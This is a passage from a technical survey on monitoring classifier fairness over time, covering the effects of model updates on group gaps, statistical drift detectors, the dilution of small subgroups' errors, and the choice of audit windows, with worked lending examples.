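| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Widened | No detectable effect |
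| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Narrowed | Stable, and wider than in the original model in later years |

The article's discussion says the updates narrowed the pneumonia model's accuracy gap by sex, but the statistical test in its results found no significant effect (p = 0.73 to 0.75).

The gap in calibration between men and women had narrowed because predictions for men got worse. The updates improved calibration for both groups, but more for men, so the gap widened again. The updates would therefore look harmful in an audit that reported only the gap. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* addresses the statistical question of whether an update really reduced a gap.

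Full retraining might be expected to do better than recalibration, since it lets the model learn new relations. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, compared several ways of retraining on four US data sets of young people with type 1 diabetes. A logistic regression predicted whether a patient would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar in a given week. The researchers divided each data set into six batches by date and retrained the model after each batch on all past data, on the latest batch alone, or on a random sample of past data. They also kept one version that they never retrained. The table gives the average absolute gap in true positive rates, in percentage points:

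| Groups compared | Never retrained | Latest batch | Random sample | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Age | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Caregiver's education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Household income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

In every row, retraining on all past data gave a smaller gap than no retraining. According to the paper's text, retraining on the latest batch consistently amplified disparities. That is true for age, education and income when compared with using all past data, but for sex the latest batch gave the smallest gap.

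Much of each figure may be noise. The four data sets have 496 participants between them, so an average batch has only about 17 to 30 patients across both groups. Absolute gaps can't cancel out, so their average is well above zero even when there is no disparity. If each group had 20 high-risk weeks and the model caught 60% of them in both groups on average, the absolute gap would still average about 12 points. Differences of two or three points between retraining methods are therefore hard to interpret, though the eight-point difference for education is more suggestive.

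Bilionis and colleagues also measured how stable each child's predictions were across model updates. Error rates don't capture this, because two versions of a model can have the same false negative rate for a group but miss different people. A child's predictions counted as unstable if more than a fifth of them flipped between successive versions, which happened for 5.4% of children from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. In a study of this size, that is roughly a dozen children or fewer in each group, so the difference is weak evidence. The measure is still useful, because a family that has planned care around a warning may be affected when an update withdraws it, even if the group's error rate stays the same.

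### Fairness methods when the inputs change

Some developers build a fairness criterion into the classifier by adjusting the training data, the training objective or the finished predictions. Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Still Fair?*, tested seven such methods on data from later periods than the training data. Three of their five data sets have dates. One is a synthetic set of about 320,000 bank records modelled on real fraud data, and the other two cover students on two courses at an Australian university between 2015 and 2020. The remaining two have no dates, so the researchers shifted the inputs artificially.

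No method consistently kept both its accuracy and its fairness. On one of the courses, the model with the largest gap in positive predictions before the pandemic had the smallest gap in 2020. A developer who used the earlier data to choose the fairest model would have rejected it.

The amount of change in the inputs was also a poor guide to changes in fairness. Deho and colleagues measured it with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones, and compared students by citizenship. On the other course, the inputs had shifted more for the less privileged group, by 0.15 before the pandemic and 0.20 during it. Yet for one model, the difference in overall error rates was 6 points in one direction in the earlier period and 7 points in the opposite direction in 2020. An auditor could not tell from monitoring inputs alone which group was worse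 off. Such monitoring may still help to rule out problems, since the models showed little unfairness in the bank data, where the most important inputs barely changed.

The student results deserve some caution. The two courses had 1,427 and 1,246 students over six years, so each later period contains only a fraction of them. The researchers retrained each model on 200 resampled versions of the training data but tested all of them on the same later students, so their error bars omit the chance variation from testing on few students. They also assumed, without testing, that the relation between inputs and outcomes stayed the same. That is hard to believe of 2020, when the pandemic disrupted teaching, so some of what they attribute to covariate shift may be concept drift.

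### Systems in use

*Applied and Filtered* audits real decisions by a Barcelona employment agency, whose staff search a commercial platform, TalentClue, and choose which candidates to shortlist for an employer. The audit covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022. The narrowing gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates, described in the last section, is a gap in selection rates, which can change while error rates stay the same, as the first section explained. The records don't systematically include candidates' qualifications or the employers' later decisions, so nobody can calculate how often the agency overlooked a suitable woman.

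Both groups' shortlisting rates roughly halved over the period. If the gap had shrunk in proportion, it would have fallen from 6.5 points to about 3.3. It fell to under 1.3, so a proportional decline can't explain the whole change. The remainder could reflect fairer treatment or a change in who applied for what. The two end points are also less reliable because the 2017 figure covers only the last four months of that year and 24% of all records lack the candidate's gender.

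In Barcelona the applicants, the vacancies, the staff's habits and the platform could all have changed. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, removed most of these possibilities by asking language models the same questions again a year later. Each model read a startup pitch with a founder's profile and decided whether to invest and how much. Each comparison over time used the same pitch, with profiles that varied the founder's university and name, which signalled gender and origin. Each run presented 216 profiles 25 times each, for 5,400 calls. Facchini made 248,400 calls in total, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

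Of the four models from 2025, only a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. It gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than founders from other universities in 2025, and €12,966 more in 2026. In standard deviations (Cohen's d), this premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37. A premium for French names over White American ones fell from 0.30 to zero, while a small premium for women showed no clear change (0.18, then 0.22). When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the elite premium was 0.38, so it had moved far less in those five weeks than in the year before.

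The strength of this evidence depends on whether an auditor wants to generalise beyond the 36 names in the experiment. For those names, the falls in the elite and French premiums are statistically significant. A stricter test treats the names as a sample of all possible names. In that test, the nine effects still changed jointly (p = 0.005), but no single effect changed detectably after correction for multiple tests. The prompts were identical to the byte, so a change in the inputs can't be the cause. The provider may have altered how it serves the model or replaced it without notice. The starting point is also somewhat uncertain, because the 2025 run did not record which model answered. Facchini identifies the model from the code that made the requests.

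The replacements for retired models differed more. DeepSeek's newer model funded elite founders 33 points more often than others, up from 7 points for its predecessor. Among funded founders, the elite advantage in amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor monitoring only the amounts would have reported a large improvement. From Mistral's older model to its newer one, the elite premium rose from 0.23 to 0.51 standard deviations but fell slightly in euros, because the newer model's amounts varied much less.

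These are differences in treatment rather than in error rates, since nobody knows which of the invented startups deserved the money. An elite degree is also not a protected characteristic, and Facchini doesn't claim that the premium is unfair. The experiment is most useful as evidence that a gap can change even when the organisation using the system has changed nothing.

Property tax in Cook County, Illinois, shows the reverse, where a gap changed while the system's outputs stayed fixed. The county reassesses homes every three years, and assessed values stay the same in between while market prices move. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) measured how the ratio of assessed value to sale price varies with the price. In the southern suburbs in 2017, a home that sold for twice as much as another had a ratio about 27% lower, so owners of cheaper homes paid too much tax relative to owners of expensive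 ones. By 2022, prices had nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and risen by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Before any reassessment, the 27% difference had fallen to about 23%.

Market changes can make a model update hard to evaluate. The county introduced a machine-learning model in Chicago in 2021 and in the southern suburbs in 2023. The model removed about half of the bias against cheaper homes in Chicago but had no detectable effect in the southern suburbs. According to Liu, the market had already corrected part of the bias in the suburbs, and then prices stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had risen fastest, which left the new values too high. An evaluation of either place alone would have attributed the market's effect to the model. The system estimates prices and isn't a classifier, but a lender who updates a classifier during a recovery has the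 same difficulty separating the effect of the update from that of the recovery.

The group of patients who receive predictions can also change. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes a model that Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses to flag patients at risk of suicidal behaviour. In its first year, a typical month had one true case for every 19 patients flagged. In February 2021 the hospital began using the model on a much broader population, and the figure rose to 136. Among patients like those screened originally, it stayed at about 22. A monthly chart for the whole hospital would have made it look as if the model had broken down, when the hospital had changed whom it was screening.

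### Pooled and windowed verdicts on the same data

None of these studies compares a pooled verdict with windowed verdicts for the same measure on the same data. Davis and colleagues compare a single test on 2013 data with quarterly results, but do not report the gap for the ten years combined. The Barcelona audit comes close. Over the whole period, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The difference was not statistically significant, so an audit of pooled hiring outcomes would have passed the agency. But the yearly gaps are for shortlisting, an earlier stage, so comparing them with the pooled hiring result mixes the effect of time with the effect of the stage.

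One study, *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), allows a whole-period result to be compared with a sequential one. It replayed records from COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, in the order in which they arose in Broward County, Florida. The monitor checked equalized odds with a tolerance of 10 points. The first confirmed outcomes took two years to arrive, and the monitor found a violation less than a month later. The news organisation ProPublica had already reported a racial disparity from the same data taken as a whole. The two approaches agree, as they should when a gap is large from the start. The replay shows how soon a monitor could have detected the violation, but it doesn't test the case in which a pooled audit passes and a windowed one fails.

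Experiments with simulated drift can't settle how often that case arises either, because the researchers choose the drift. They can measure whether a monitor reacts to it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested a CUSUM monitor by moving a corrected gap 60% of the way back to its original size, and notes that it observed no drift in production. *KAISEN* also used injected drift, and describes its monitoring as an initial probe.

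The surgical records would allow a direct comparison, since they contain each group's outcomes by quarter. If a gap changes linearly and cases are spread evenly over time, the pooled gap equals the gap at the midpoint, which for this study is late 2018. The pneumonia model's racial gap in accuracy is a good candidate because it started in Black patients' favour, so early quarters would offset later ones. If, for illustration, it ran from 1.3 points in their favour to 5 points against them, the pooled gap would be about 1.9 points against them. The model would pass an audit with a 3-point tolerance, even though the gap would have exceeded 3 points for the last three years.

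## Drift detectors from streaming research and small subgroups

Davis and colleagues could search ten years of quarterly figures for a trend. Someone running a classifier has to decide much sooner whether the latest rise in an error rate is a real change or noise. Drift detectors make that decision by a fixed rule. Researchers designed most of them to trigger retraining, so the usual input is a single stream of errors covering everybody, as it was for ADWIN in the surgical study.

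### Three classic detectors

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, dates from 2004. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, treat each prediction as a coin toss that comes up right or wrong. After i cases, p_i is the share of errors so far, and its standard deviation is

s_i = √(p_i (1 − p_i) / i)

DDM stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2 s_min, and declares drift when the sum reaches p_min + 3 s_min. The learning algorithm then builds a new model from the cases since the warning. If the error rate falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and the model stays the same.

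Group B in the lender's opening table has 100 defaults a month. The classifier misses 6% of them until June, so after 600 defaults p is 6% and s is about 1 point. The warning level is 7.9% and the drift level is 8.9%. If the monthly rates hold exactly, DDM gives a warning in September and declares drift in mid-October, when the pooled gap still favours B. DDM uses the same running average as the pooled audit, but compares it with B's earlier average instead of A's.

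That average makes DDM slow when the history is long. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 20%, DDM needs about 640 more cases to declare drift after a history of 10,000 cases, and about 6,000 more after a million. DDM can also raise a false alarm at the start of a stream. With a 6% miss rate, there is a 16% chance that a group's first 30 cases include no misses. If DDM starts checking at that point, p_min and s_min are both zero, and the next miss sets off an alarm.

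CUSUM, Page's method from 1954, keeps no record of the distant past. The survey by Gama et al. (2013) gives the rule as

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + x_t − δ), starting from g_0 = 0

Here x_t is the latest deviation from the expected value, and δ is a change small enough to ignore. When g_t exceeds a threshold λ, the detector raises an alarm and resets g_t to zero. Suppose the lender expects to miss 6% of B's defaulters and chooses a δ of 5 points. Each missed defaulter then adds 0.89 to the sum, and each flagged one subtracts 0.11. The sum tends to fall back to zero as long as the miss rate is below 11%. On average it rises by 3 in September and by 7 in October, so with a threshold of 8 the alarm comes late in October. A lower δ or λ would bring the alarm forward but cause more false alarms. The rule detects only increases, so detecting decreases requires a mirrored version.

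The Page-Hinkley test is a variant for cases where nobody knows the normal error rate in advance. It measures each observation against the mean of the stream so far:

m_T = Σ (x_t − mean up to t − δ), summed from t = 1 to T

The detector raises an alarm when m_T exceeds its lowest earlier value by more than λ. The drawback is that a slow drift also raises the running mean. If an error rate climbs linearly from the first case, the running mean climbs half as fast, so only half of the rise counts towards the sum.

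ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, spares the user the choice of a window length. As Bifet and Gavaldà explain in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, the algorithm keeps a window W that grows for as long as its contents look consistent. It splits the window into an older part W0 and a newer part W1 at many different points. If the means of the two parts ever differ by more than a bound, it drops the older part, and that cut serves as the alarm. The bound is

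ε_cut = √( ln(4|W|/α) / (2m) ), where m = 2 / (1/|W0| + 1/|W1|)

The bars denote the number of values in each part, and the user sets the confidence parameter α. If the mean has not changed, the probability of a cut at any one step is at most α. If the true means of two parts differ by more than twice ε_cut, ADWIN drops the older part with probability at least 1 − α.

For group B, ADWIN raises an alarm late in November with an α of 0.2, the default that Gama et al. mention, and in December with an α of 0.001. It is slower than DDM here because its bound holds for any values between 0 and 1, and so allows for a variance of up to 0.25. That is more than four times the variance of an error stream with a 6% miss rate. The same bound gives ADWIN a proven limit on false alarms at each step, which DDM lacks.

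To monitor errors, all three detectors need the true outcome of every case. DDM was built for a setting where feedback follows each decision, but the lender's loans may take a year to default. CUSUM and ADWIN accept any series of numbers, so they can also monitor inputs or predicted risks. However, *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that detecting a change in P(Y given X) typically requires labelled data.

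The usual thresholds and guarantees also assume that cases are independent. Loans often aren't, since an unforeseen factory closure can make many borrowers default. If borrowers come in clusters of 20 and errors within a cluster have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the error count is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times what the formulas assume. A detector with the standard threshold would then raise more false alarms than its design allows.

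### The dilution penalty

Let p now stand for a group's share of the stream, and suppose that the group's error rate rises by d while everyone else's stays the same. The overall error rate rises by only p × d. A rise stands out from noise once it exceeds some multiple k of the standard error, which for n cases with error rate e is √(e(1 − e)/n). Setting the rise equal to k standard errors and solving for n gives the number of cases needed to detect the change from the overall rate:

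n = k² e(1 − e) / (pd)²

A detector that follows only the group has to find a rise of d, which takes k² e(1 − e)/d² of the group's cases. Since the group supplies a share p of the stream, those cases arrive over a longer stretch of it:

n = k² e(1 − e) / (p d²)

The overall detector therefore needs 1/p times as many cases. The table shows the numbers for a group whose error rate rises from 10% to 20%, with an overall error rate of about 10% and k = 3.

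| Group's share of the stream | Rise in the overall rate | Cases needed, overall rate | Cases needed, group's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 324 | 162 |
| 10% | 1 point | 8,100 | 810 |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 32,400 | 1,620 |
| 2% | 0.2 points | 202,500 | 4,050 |

For the 2% group, detecting a change in the error rate takes 50 times as long when monitoring the overall rate as when monitoring the group's own rate. In a system that handles 1,000 cases a week, that means almost four years instead of a month.

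The factor of 1/p is approximate because a group's error count becomes noisier as its error rate moves towards 50%. With the variance for a 20% error rate instead of 10%, the 2% group needs 144 of its own cases instead of 81, and the advantage shrinks from 50-fold to 28-fold. Both columns also assume that the earlier error rate is known exactly. If the errors are missed defaults, the 4,050 cases must all be defaults, which correspond to about 40,500 loans at a default rate of 10%.

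ADWIN's guarantee also depends on the square of the change in error rate. Bifet and Gavaldà show that if an error rate jumps by Δ after a long stable period of t0 cases, ADWIN very probably detects the jump within (8/Δ²) × ln(4t0/α) cases. If the error rate of a group that makes up 2% of the stream rises by 20 percentage points, the overall rate rises by 0.4 points, and 8/Δ² is 500,000. Within the group, 8/Δ² is 200, and it takes 10,000 cases of the whole stream to collect 200 from the group. The logarithm multiplies both the 500,000 and the 10,000 by roughly 10 to 25, so the guarantee is of little practical use to anyone who watches only the overall rate.

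In the lender's case, group B accounts for a tenth of the defaults. DDM declares drift in mid-October when run on B alone. When run on both groups together, it gives its first warning in December and doesn't declare drift by the end of the year. ADWIN raises no alarm on the combined stream. The combined monthly rate rises by 2 points over the year, but with 12,000 defaults and an α of 0.2, ε_cut is never less than 3.2 points.

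Detectors that use only inputs have the same weakness. *Learning Unbiased Cluster Descriptors for Interpretable Imbalanced Concept Drift Detection* (2026) points out that changes in a small cluster of cases barely affect the overall distribution, so methods that compare whole distributions tend to miss them.

An overall detector does better when a badly served group grows. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applied CUSUM to the overall sensitivity of a cancer-detection model, in a simulation with batches of 1,000 cases. After the hundredth batch, the researchers added more Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients and more patients aged 80 or over, two groups for whom the model worked less well. CUSUM quickly detected the resulting fall in overall sensitivity. But the model's sensitivity within each group stayed the same, so the result is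 no evidence that the monitor would detect a model getting worse for a group that stays small.

### A benchmark with drift in one subgroup

*A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) measures how small a drifting group can be before standard detectors miss it. Its Subgroup Agrawal Drift benchmark uses a well-known generator of artificial loan applications. Each application has nine attributes, such as salary, age and house value, and one of ten rules determines whether the loan is approved.

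For each run, the program picks a random subgroup of a chosen size, for example people within certain ranges of age and salary. A second approval rule gradually replaces the first for this subgroup only. A small decision tree, trained on 10,000 applications under the first rule, makes predictions for 200 batches of 1,000 applications. The change is centred on the hundredth batch and has a nominal width of 100 batches. The researchers ran 100 experiments for each subgroup size from 1% to 100% of the population, half of them without drift.

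They tested DDM and three related detectors. EDDM tracks the number of cases between errors, HDDM replaces DDM's normal approximation with Hoeffding's inequality, and FHDDM applies that inequality to a short sliding window. All four were nearly perfect when the drifting subgroup made up about 10% of the population or more, and none was satisfactory for smaller subgroups. The false alarm rate hardly depended on subgroup size, so the detectors failed by missing drifts. As subgroup size increased, DDM's miss rate fell earliest and most sharply, while EDDM still missed drifts in fairly large subgroups.

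In one example, the drifting subgroup was 2% of the population. The tree's accuracy for that subgroup fell to zero, while its overall accuracy fell by about 2%. The dilution formula suggests that a drop of this size should stand out after roughly 2,000 to 4,000 cases, or two to four batches, if the overall error rate is between 10% and 25%. One likely reason the detectors did so badly on subgroups below 10% of the population is that most drifts in the benchmark were milder than this example. Two approval rules picked at random may agree about many members of a subgroup, so its error rate may rise by much less than 100 points. The slow transition also lets a running average absorb the change. The formula is best read as giving the minimum number of cases needed under good conditions.

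The 10% figure is specific to this set-up. By the formula, the smallest detectable group depends on the product of p and d and on the length of the stream. The test also gave the detectors an advantage, because Giobergia and colleagues tuned each one on the benchmark itself and used 30% of the experiments to choose how many alarms in a run should count as a detection. An operator who has to react to the first alarm cannot wait until the stream ends to count alarms. The results show whether a detector detected the drift, but not how long it took.

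### Searching for the drifting group

An auditor who knows which groups matter can run one detector for each. But drift may affect a group that nobody listed, such as the young women in private employment in the census example from the first section. Giobergia and de Alfaro built a tool called DriftInspector to find such groups.

DriftInspector first makes a list of groups from the training data. Each group is an itemset, a combination of attribute values such as "female, under 36, private sector". Algorithms for mining frequent itemsets find every combination that covers at least a chosen share of the data, which was 1% in the experiments. After deployment, the tool counts correct and incorrect predictions for every group on the list, once in the reference window and once in the current one. With a correct and b incorrect predictions in a window, the estimated accuracy and its variance are

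μ = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

ν = (a + 1)(b + 1) / ((a + b + 2)² (a + b + 3))

The difference between the reference window R and the current window C, in units of its standard error, is

t = |μ_R − μ_C| / √(ν_R + ν_C)

The tool declares drift if t exceeds 5 for any group. The whole population is one of the groups, so the tool can also detect general drift.

The main tests used two data sets. Adult contains census records of 48,842 people, and the classifier predicts their income bracket. CelebA contains about 200,000 celebrity face photographs. The researchers divided the test half of each data set into 30 batches and created drift in a randomly chosen subgroup. They flipped the true labels of some of the subgroup's members in Adult and blurred the subgroup's images in CelebA. They left the first ten batches unchanged, increased the disturbance over the next ten and held it constant for the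 last ten. The table gives the detectors' error rates, averaged over subgroups of different sizes.

| Detector | Drifts missed, Adult | False alarms, Adult | Drifts missed, CelebA | False alarms, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 14.6% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| DDM | 25.3% | 1.8% | 12.1% | 6.7% |
| Page-Hinkley | 26.0% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 56.6% |
| ADWIN | 45.4% | 0.0% | 24.3% | 0.0% |
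| HDDM | 45.6% | 2.4% | 20.8% | 8.3% |

On Adult, all the detectors in the table are nearly perfect once the subgroup reaches about 10% of the population, so they differ mainly on smaller subgroups.

DriftInspector monitored each subgroup, while its competitors had only the overall error stream, so the comparison is less informative about the detectors themselves. Part of DriftInspector's lead must come from avoiding dilution, which DDM would also avoid if it ran on each group separately. In the preprint, Giobergia and de Alfaro consider comparing the detectors this way, but they found it too slow to do in full and report only running times. DriftInspector was about 100 times faster than the next fastest method. That speed matters when searching hundreds of thousands of groups, but an auditor with a dozen named groups could run any of these detectors on each one.

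The settings would have to change, though, because in these tests DDM could not declare drift until it had processed 4,000 cases. The lender's group B would take 40 months to produce that many defaults.

### The price of a wide search

On Adult, DriftInspector monitors 192,099 groups, so chance alone will produce some large differences. If t followed a normal distribution, it would exceed 5 about once in 1.7 million tests, so the expected number of false alarms across all the groups would be 0.11. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error probability by the number of tests, would put the threshold at about 5.2 for a 5% chance of any false alarm. Giobergia and de Alfaro instead chose 5 because it was roughly the value that best separated runs with drift from runs without it, for subgroups below 10% of Adult. The groups overlap heavily, so those that exceed the threshold by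 chance tend to do so in the same runs, which may be why only 1.6% of the runs without drift gave a false alarm.

Such a high threshold makes the tool insensitive to moderate changes in small groups. Each window on Adult holds about 4,070 people, so a group that makes up 1% of them has about 41 members. If the classifier got 37 of the 41 right in the reference window, t would exceed 5 only if it got 17 or fewer right in the current window. Flipping labels can easily cause a drop that large, since it turns every correct prediction into an error. The drifts that Davis and colleagues found in hospital records were much smaller.

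A wide search makes drift in any one group harder to detect, as the lender's group B shows. With January to June as the reference window and December as the current one, the rise in B's miss rate from 6% to 26% gives a t of 4.6, which is below DriftInspector's threshold for declaring drift. An auditor who monitors only A and B could reasonably use a threshold of 3, which B's t would cross in October. This is a strong argument for naming the most important groups in advance and giving them their own, lower thresholds, with a broad search as a supplement.

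It is also unclear how well the threshold of 5 transfers to other data. Giobergia and de Alfaro tested it on four artificial streams with drift in the whole population. The detector made no errors on two. On a third, which simulates a faulty digital display, it gave false alarms in 44.7% of the runs without drift and missed the drift in 56.2% of the runs with drift. The other detectors also did badly on that stream.

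All the drift in these experiments is artificial. Adult comes from a census at a single point in time. When Gama, Medas and colleagues ran DDM on it in 2004, they took the lack of alarms as evidence that the method was robust. The main tests of DriftInspector also compare undisturbed batches with fully disturbed ones and skip the transition. In an appendix to the preprint, Giobergia and de Alfaro slide the current window through the transition and find that detection lags behind the drift, partly because the window still contains older cases.

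Overlap between groups makes the results harder to interpret. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers blurred images of young people with wavy hair, big lips and lipstick, about 7.5% of the test set. This group ranked 17th by t, and many of the groups above it were narrower versions of it. After the researchers removed near-duplicate groups, it ranked second. Sex was not part of the group's definition, but 99.78% of its images were labeled "woman". An auditor would therefore need to check which protected groups make up most of a flagged subgroup.

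DriftInspector, like the classic detectors, compares a group with its own past. If the error rate rises by 5 points for both A and B, it may raise an alarm even though the subgroup gap is unchanged. It does not flag a gap that has been 15 points since launch, because nothing has drifted. Because t uses the absolute difference, an improvement can also trigger an alarm. An auditor who cares about the gap has to calculate it separately or use it as the detector's input.

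### Other ways to divide the data

Bifet and Gavaldà had already used local change detection for a different purpose. They put change detectors at every node of a decision tree, where each node handles the cases that match a series of conditions. When a detector signals a change, the algorithm grows an alternative branch and switches to it if that branch is more accurate. They note that running so many tests at once calls for a Bonferroni correction, but in their experiments they used a stricter confidence setting instead.

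*Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues, 2026) groups similar cases into clusters and runs a separate ADWIN detector on the errors in each. This reduced retraining effort by up to 75% with competitive accuracy, though regular retraining on a sliding window often gave the best predictions. The simulated shifts also followed clusters, which probably favours per-cluster detectors.

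Clusters help a fairness audit only if they happen to separate the affected group from the rest. If group B makes up a tenth of every cluster, a rise in its error rate is as diluted within each cluster as in the whole population. Each cluster also has fewer cases, so detection would take longer than with a single overall detector.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, present SHIFT, a method that compares two data sets, such as records from two hospitals. It tests whether prediction error has increased too much in any sizable group, rather than searching for a particular group. The user first chooses a minimum group size and a tolerance τ for the increase in average loss, a measure of prediction error. The null hypothesis is that the increase is at most τ in every group above the minimum size, so a rejection means that it exceeds τ in at least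 one such group. SHIFT tests this hypothesis separately for covariate shift and for a change in P(Y given X), which the paper calls outcome shift.

This takes less data than identifying every member of the affected group. SHIFT also avoids diluting the group's loss, because it divides the total by the size of the group. The maximum mean discrepancy, a common way to compare two distributions, would divide it by the size of the whole population. If the loss rate rises by d in a group with share p, SHIFT's result is d, while the maximum mean discrepancy gives pd, the same diluted figure as in an overall error rate. Dividing by group size still can't make up for a small number of cases.

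If SHIFT rejects the null hypothesis, it looks for an explanation in terms of a few variables, such as a change in how hospitals record a certain disease. In this step, the null hypothesis is that a given set of variables accounts for the decay, and SHIFT flags the set as a possible cause if it fails to reject that hypothesis. With little data, SHIFT will reject few of these hypotheses, so it tends to produce a long list of possible causes. Singh and colleagues therefore leave the final choice to human experts.

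Small groups remain difficult for other recent methods. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026) proposes a method with formal guarantees for finding the data points affected by drift, but leaves cases with only a few drifting points to future work. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists gradual decline within patient subgroups as an open problem when data are limited.

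### Scarce labels and classifiers that adapt

When outcomes are expensive to obtain, for example because a doctor has to review each case, an organisation can choose which cases to label. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) allocates a share ε of the labelling budget to exploring regions of the data with few recent labels or no earlier sign of trouble, and the rest to regions where predictions already look unstable.

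An auditor could apply the same idea to known groups. If the auditor randomly samples 1,000 labels a month, a group that makes up 2% of the population gets about 20, so reaching the 81 cases in the dilution example would take about four months. Reserving 100 labels a month for the group would reduce that to less than a month. The auditor would then have to reweight the overall error rate, because the sample would no longer represent the population.

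Classifiers that update themselves cause a different problem. An adaptive random forest has a drift detector for each of its trees and replaces trees whose detectors signal a change. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) finds that with the default settings of a popular software library, such a forest can prevent an outside detector that accumulates evidence, such as CUSUM, from detecting strong drifts. If the forest adapts quickly, its error rate falls again before the detector's sum reaches the threshold. Using a fixed forest avoids this problem, but accuracy was up to about 24 points lower after the most complete drifts.

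A missed alarm matters little if the classifier has recovered for everyone. But each tree's detector tracks errors across the whole population, so it also dilutes a small group's errors. A forest may recover from a general drift and still leave a small group with a higher error rate, which only that group's own error stream would show.

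## Choosing a window: noise, delay and false alarms

Running a detector on each group separately removes dilution but leaves few cases to average. The lender's gap is largest in December, when the figure for group B is based on only 100 defaults. An auditor can make that figure less noisy by adding earlier months, but the gap was smaller then, so the longer window would understate December's gap.

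### What a longer window gains and loses

If the two groups have n_A and n_B actual positives and miss rates e_A and e_B, the standard error of the gap between them is

√( e_A(1 − e_A)/n_A + e_B(1 − e_B)/n_B )

In December the classifier missed 10% of A's 900 defaulters and 26% of B's 100, so the standard error is √(0.0001 + 0.0019), or 4.5 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from B. The table repeats this calculation for longer windows that end on 31 December.

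| Window | Gap | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 16.0 | 4.5 | 7.2 to 24.8 |
| October to December | 12.0 | 2.5 | 7.2 to 16.8 |
| July to December | 6.3 | 1.6 | 3.3 to 9.4 |
| Whole year | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.7 to 3.0 |

The last quarter provides slightly better evidence than December alone that the gap exceeds the 5-point tolerance. Its gap is 2.8 standard errors above the tolerance, compared with 2.4 for December and 0.9 for the half-year. But the quarterly figure understates the December gap by 4 points.

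Longer windows also react later. The monthly gap passes 5 points in October, the three-month average in November and the six-month average in December. If B's miss rate stayed at 26%, the twelve-month average would pass 5 points in March.

The best statistical argument for pooling is that it makes constant gaps easier to detect. A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 2.8 standard errors. When both groups' miss rates are near 10%, that is 8.9 points for one month of the lender's data, 5.1 for a quarter and 2.6 for a year. If B's miss rate were 4 points above A's all year, an annual test would very probably detect the gap, but each monthly test would have only about a one-in-five chance. For a group with 10 defaults a month, an auditor can reliably detect only gaps of about 27 points or more with a month of data, compared with about 8 points or more with a year.

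### How long should the window be?

The best length depends on how fast the error rate is changing. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, split the error of a windowed average into two parts. One is bias, which is at most the largest difference between the current true rate and the true rate in any period of the window. The other is noise, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases. If the rate changes by at most Δ from one case to the next, the error for a window of k cases is of the order

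(k − 1)Δ + 1/√k

The best k is then proportional to Δ^(−2/3). When drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the estimate's error doubles.

B's miss rate rises by 4 points a month from September, or 0.04 points per default. Minimising the mean squared error gives a window of about 130 defaults, or between five and six weeks. The estimate would average about 2.6 points below the true rate, with a standard error of 3.6 points. If the rate rose by only half a point a month, the best window would be about five months.

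The best window also depends on the size of the group. For a group with 10 defaults a month and the same 4-point monthly rise, the best window would be nearly three months long but contain only 28 defaults, and the standard error would be almost 8 points. An auditor who applies one window length to every group will use a poor length for some of them.

Nobody knows the speed of drift in advance, so Han and colleagues designed an algorithm that chooses the window from the data. For every window that ends now, it calculates the average and a margin for noise. A window counts as biased only if its average differs from that of some shorter window by more than the sum of their margins. The algorithm then picks the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise. They prove that the error of the resulting estimate is at most the error bound for the best window, multiplied by a constant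 and a logarithmic factor.

Those factors matter for a group of B's size. With an overall error probability of 5% and the monthly rates in the example, the margin is 36 points for December alone and 5 points for the whole year. The 15-point difference between B's December rate and its annual rate is therefore too small to count as bias, as is the difference for every other window. The algorithm would keep all twelve months and estimate B's current miss rate at 11.2%. If B had 1,000 defaults a month, the algorithm would reject the twelve-month window, so the method suits large groups better than the small ones that worry auditors most.

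Experiments on detection show the same trade-offs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) found that smaller windows worked better for abrupt changes and larger ones for gradual changes, and settled on a moderate length. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) notes that a sliding window shortens detection delays but makes a monitor more sensitive to the cases in the window, which raises the chance of a false alarm.

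### The largest of twelve gaps

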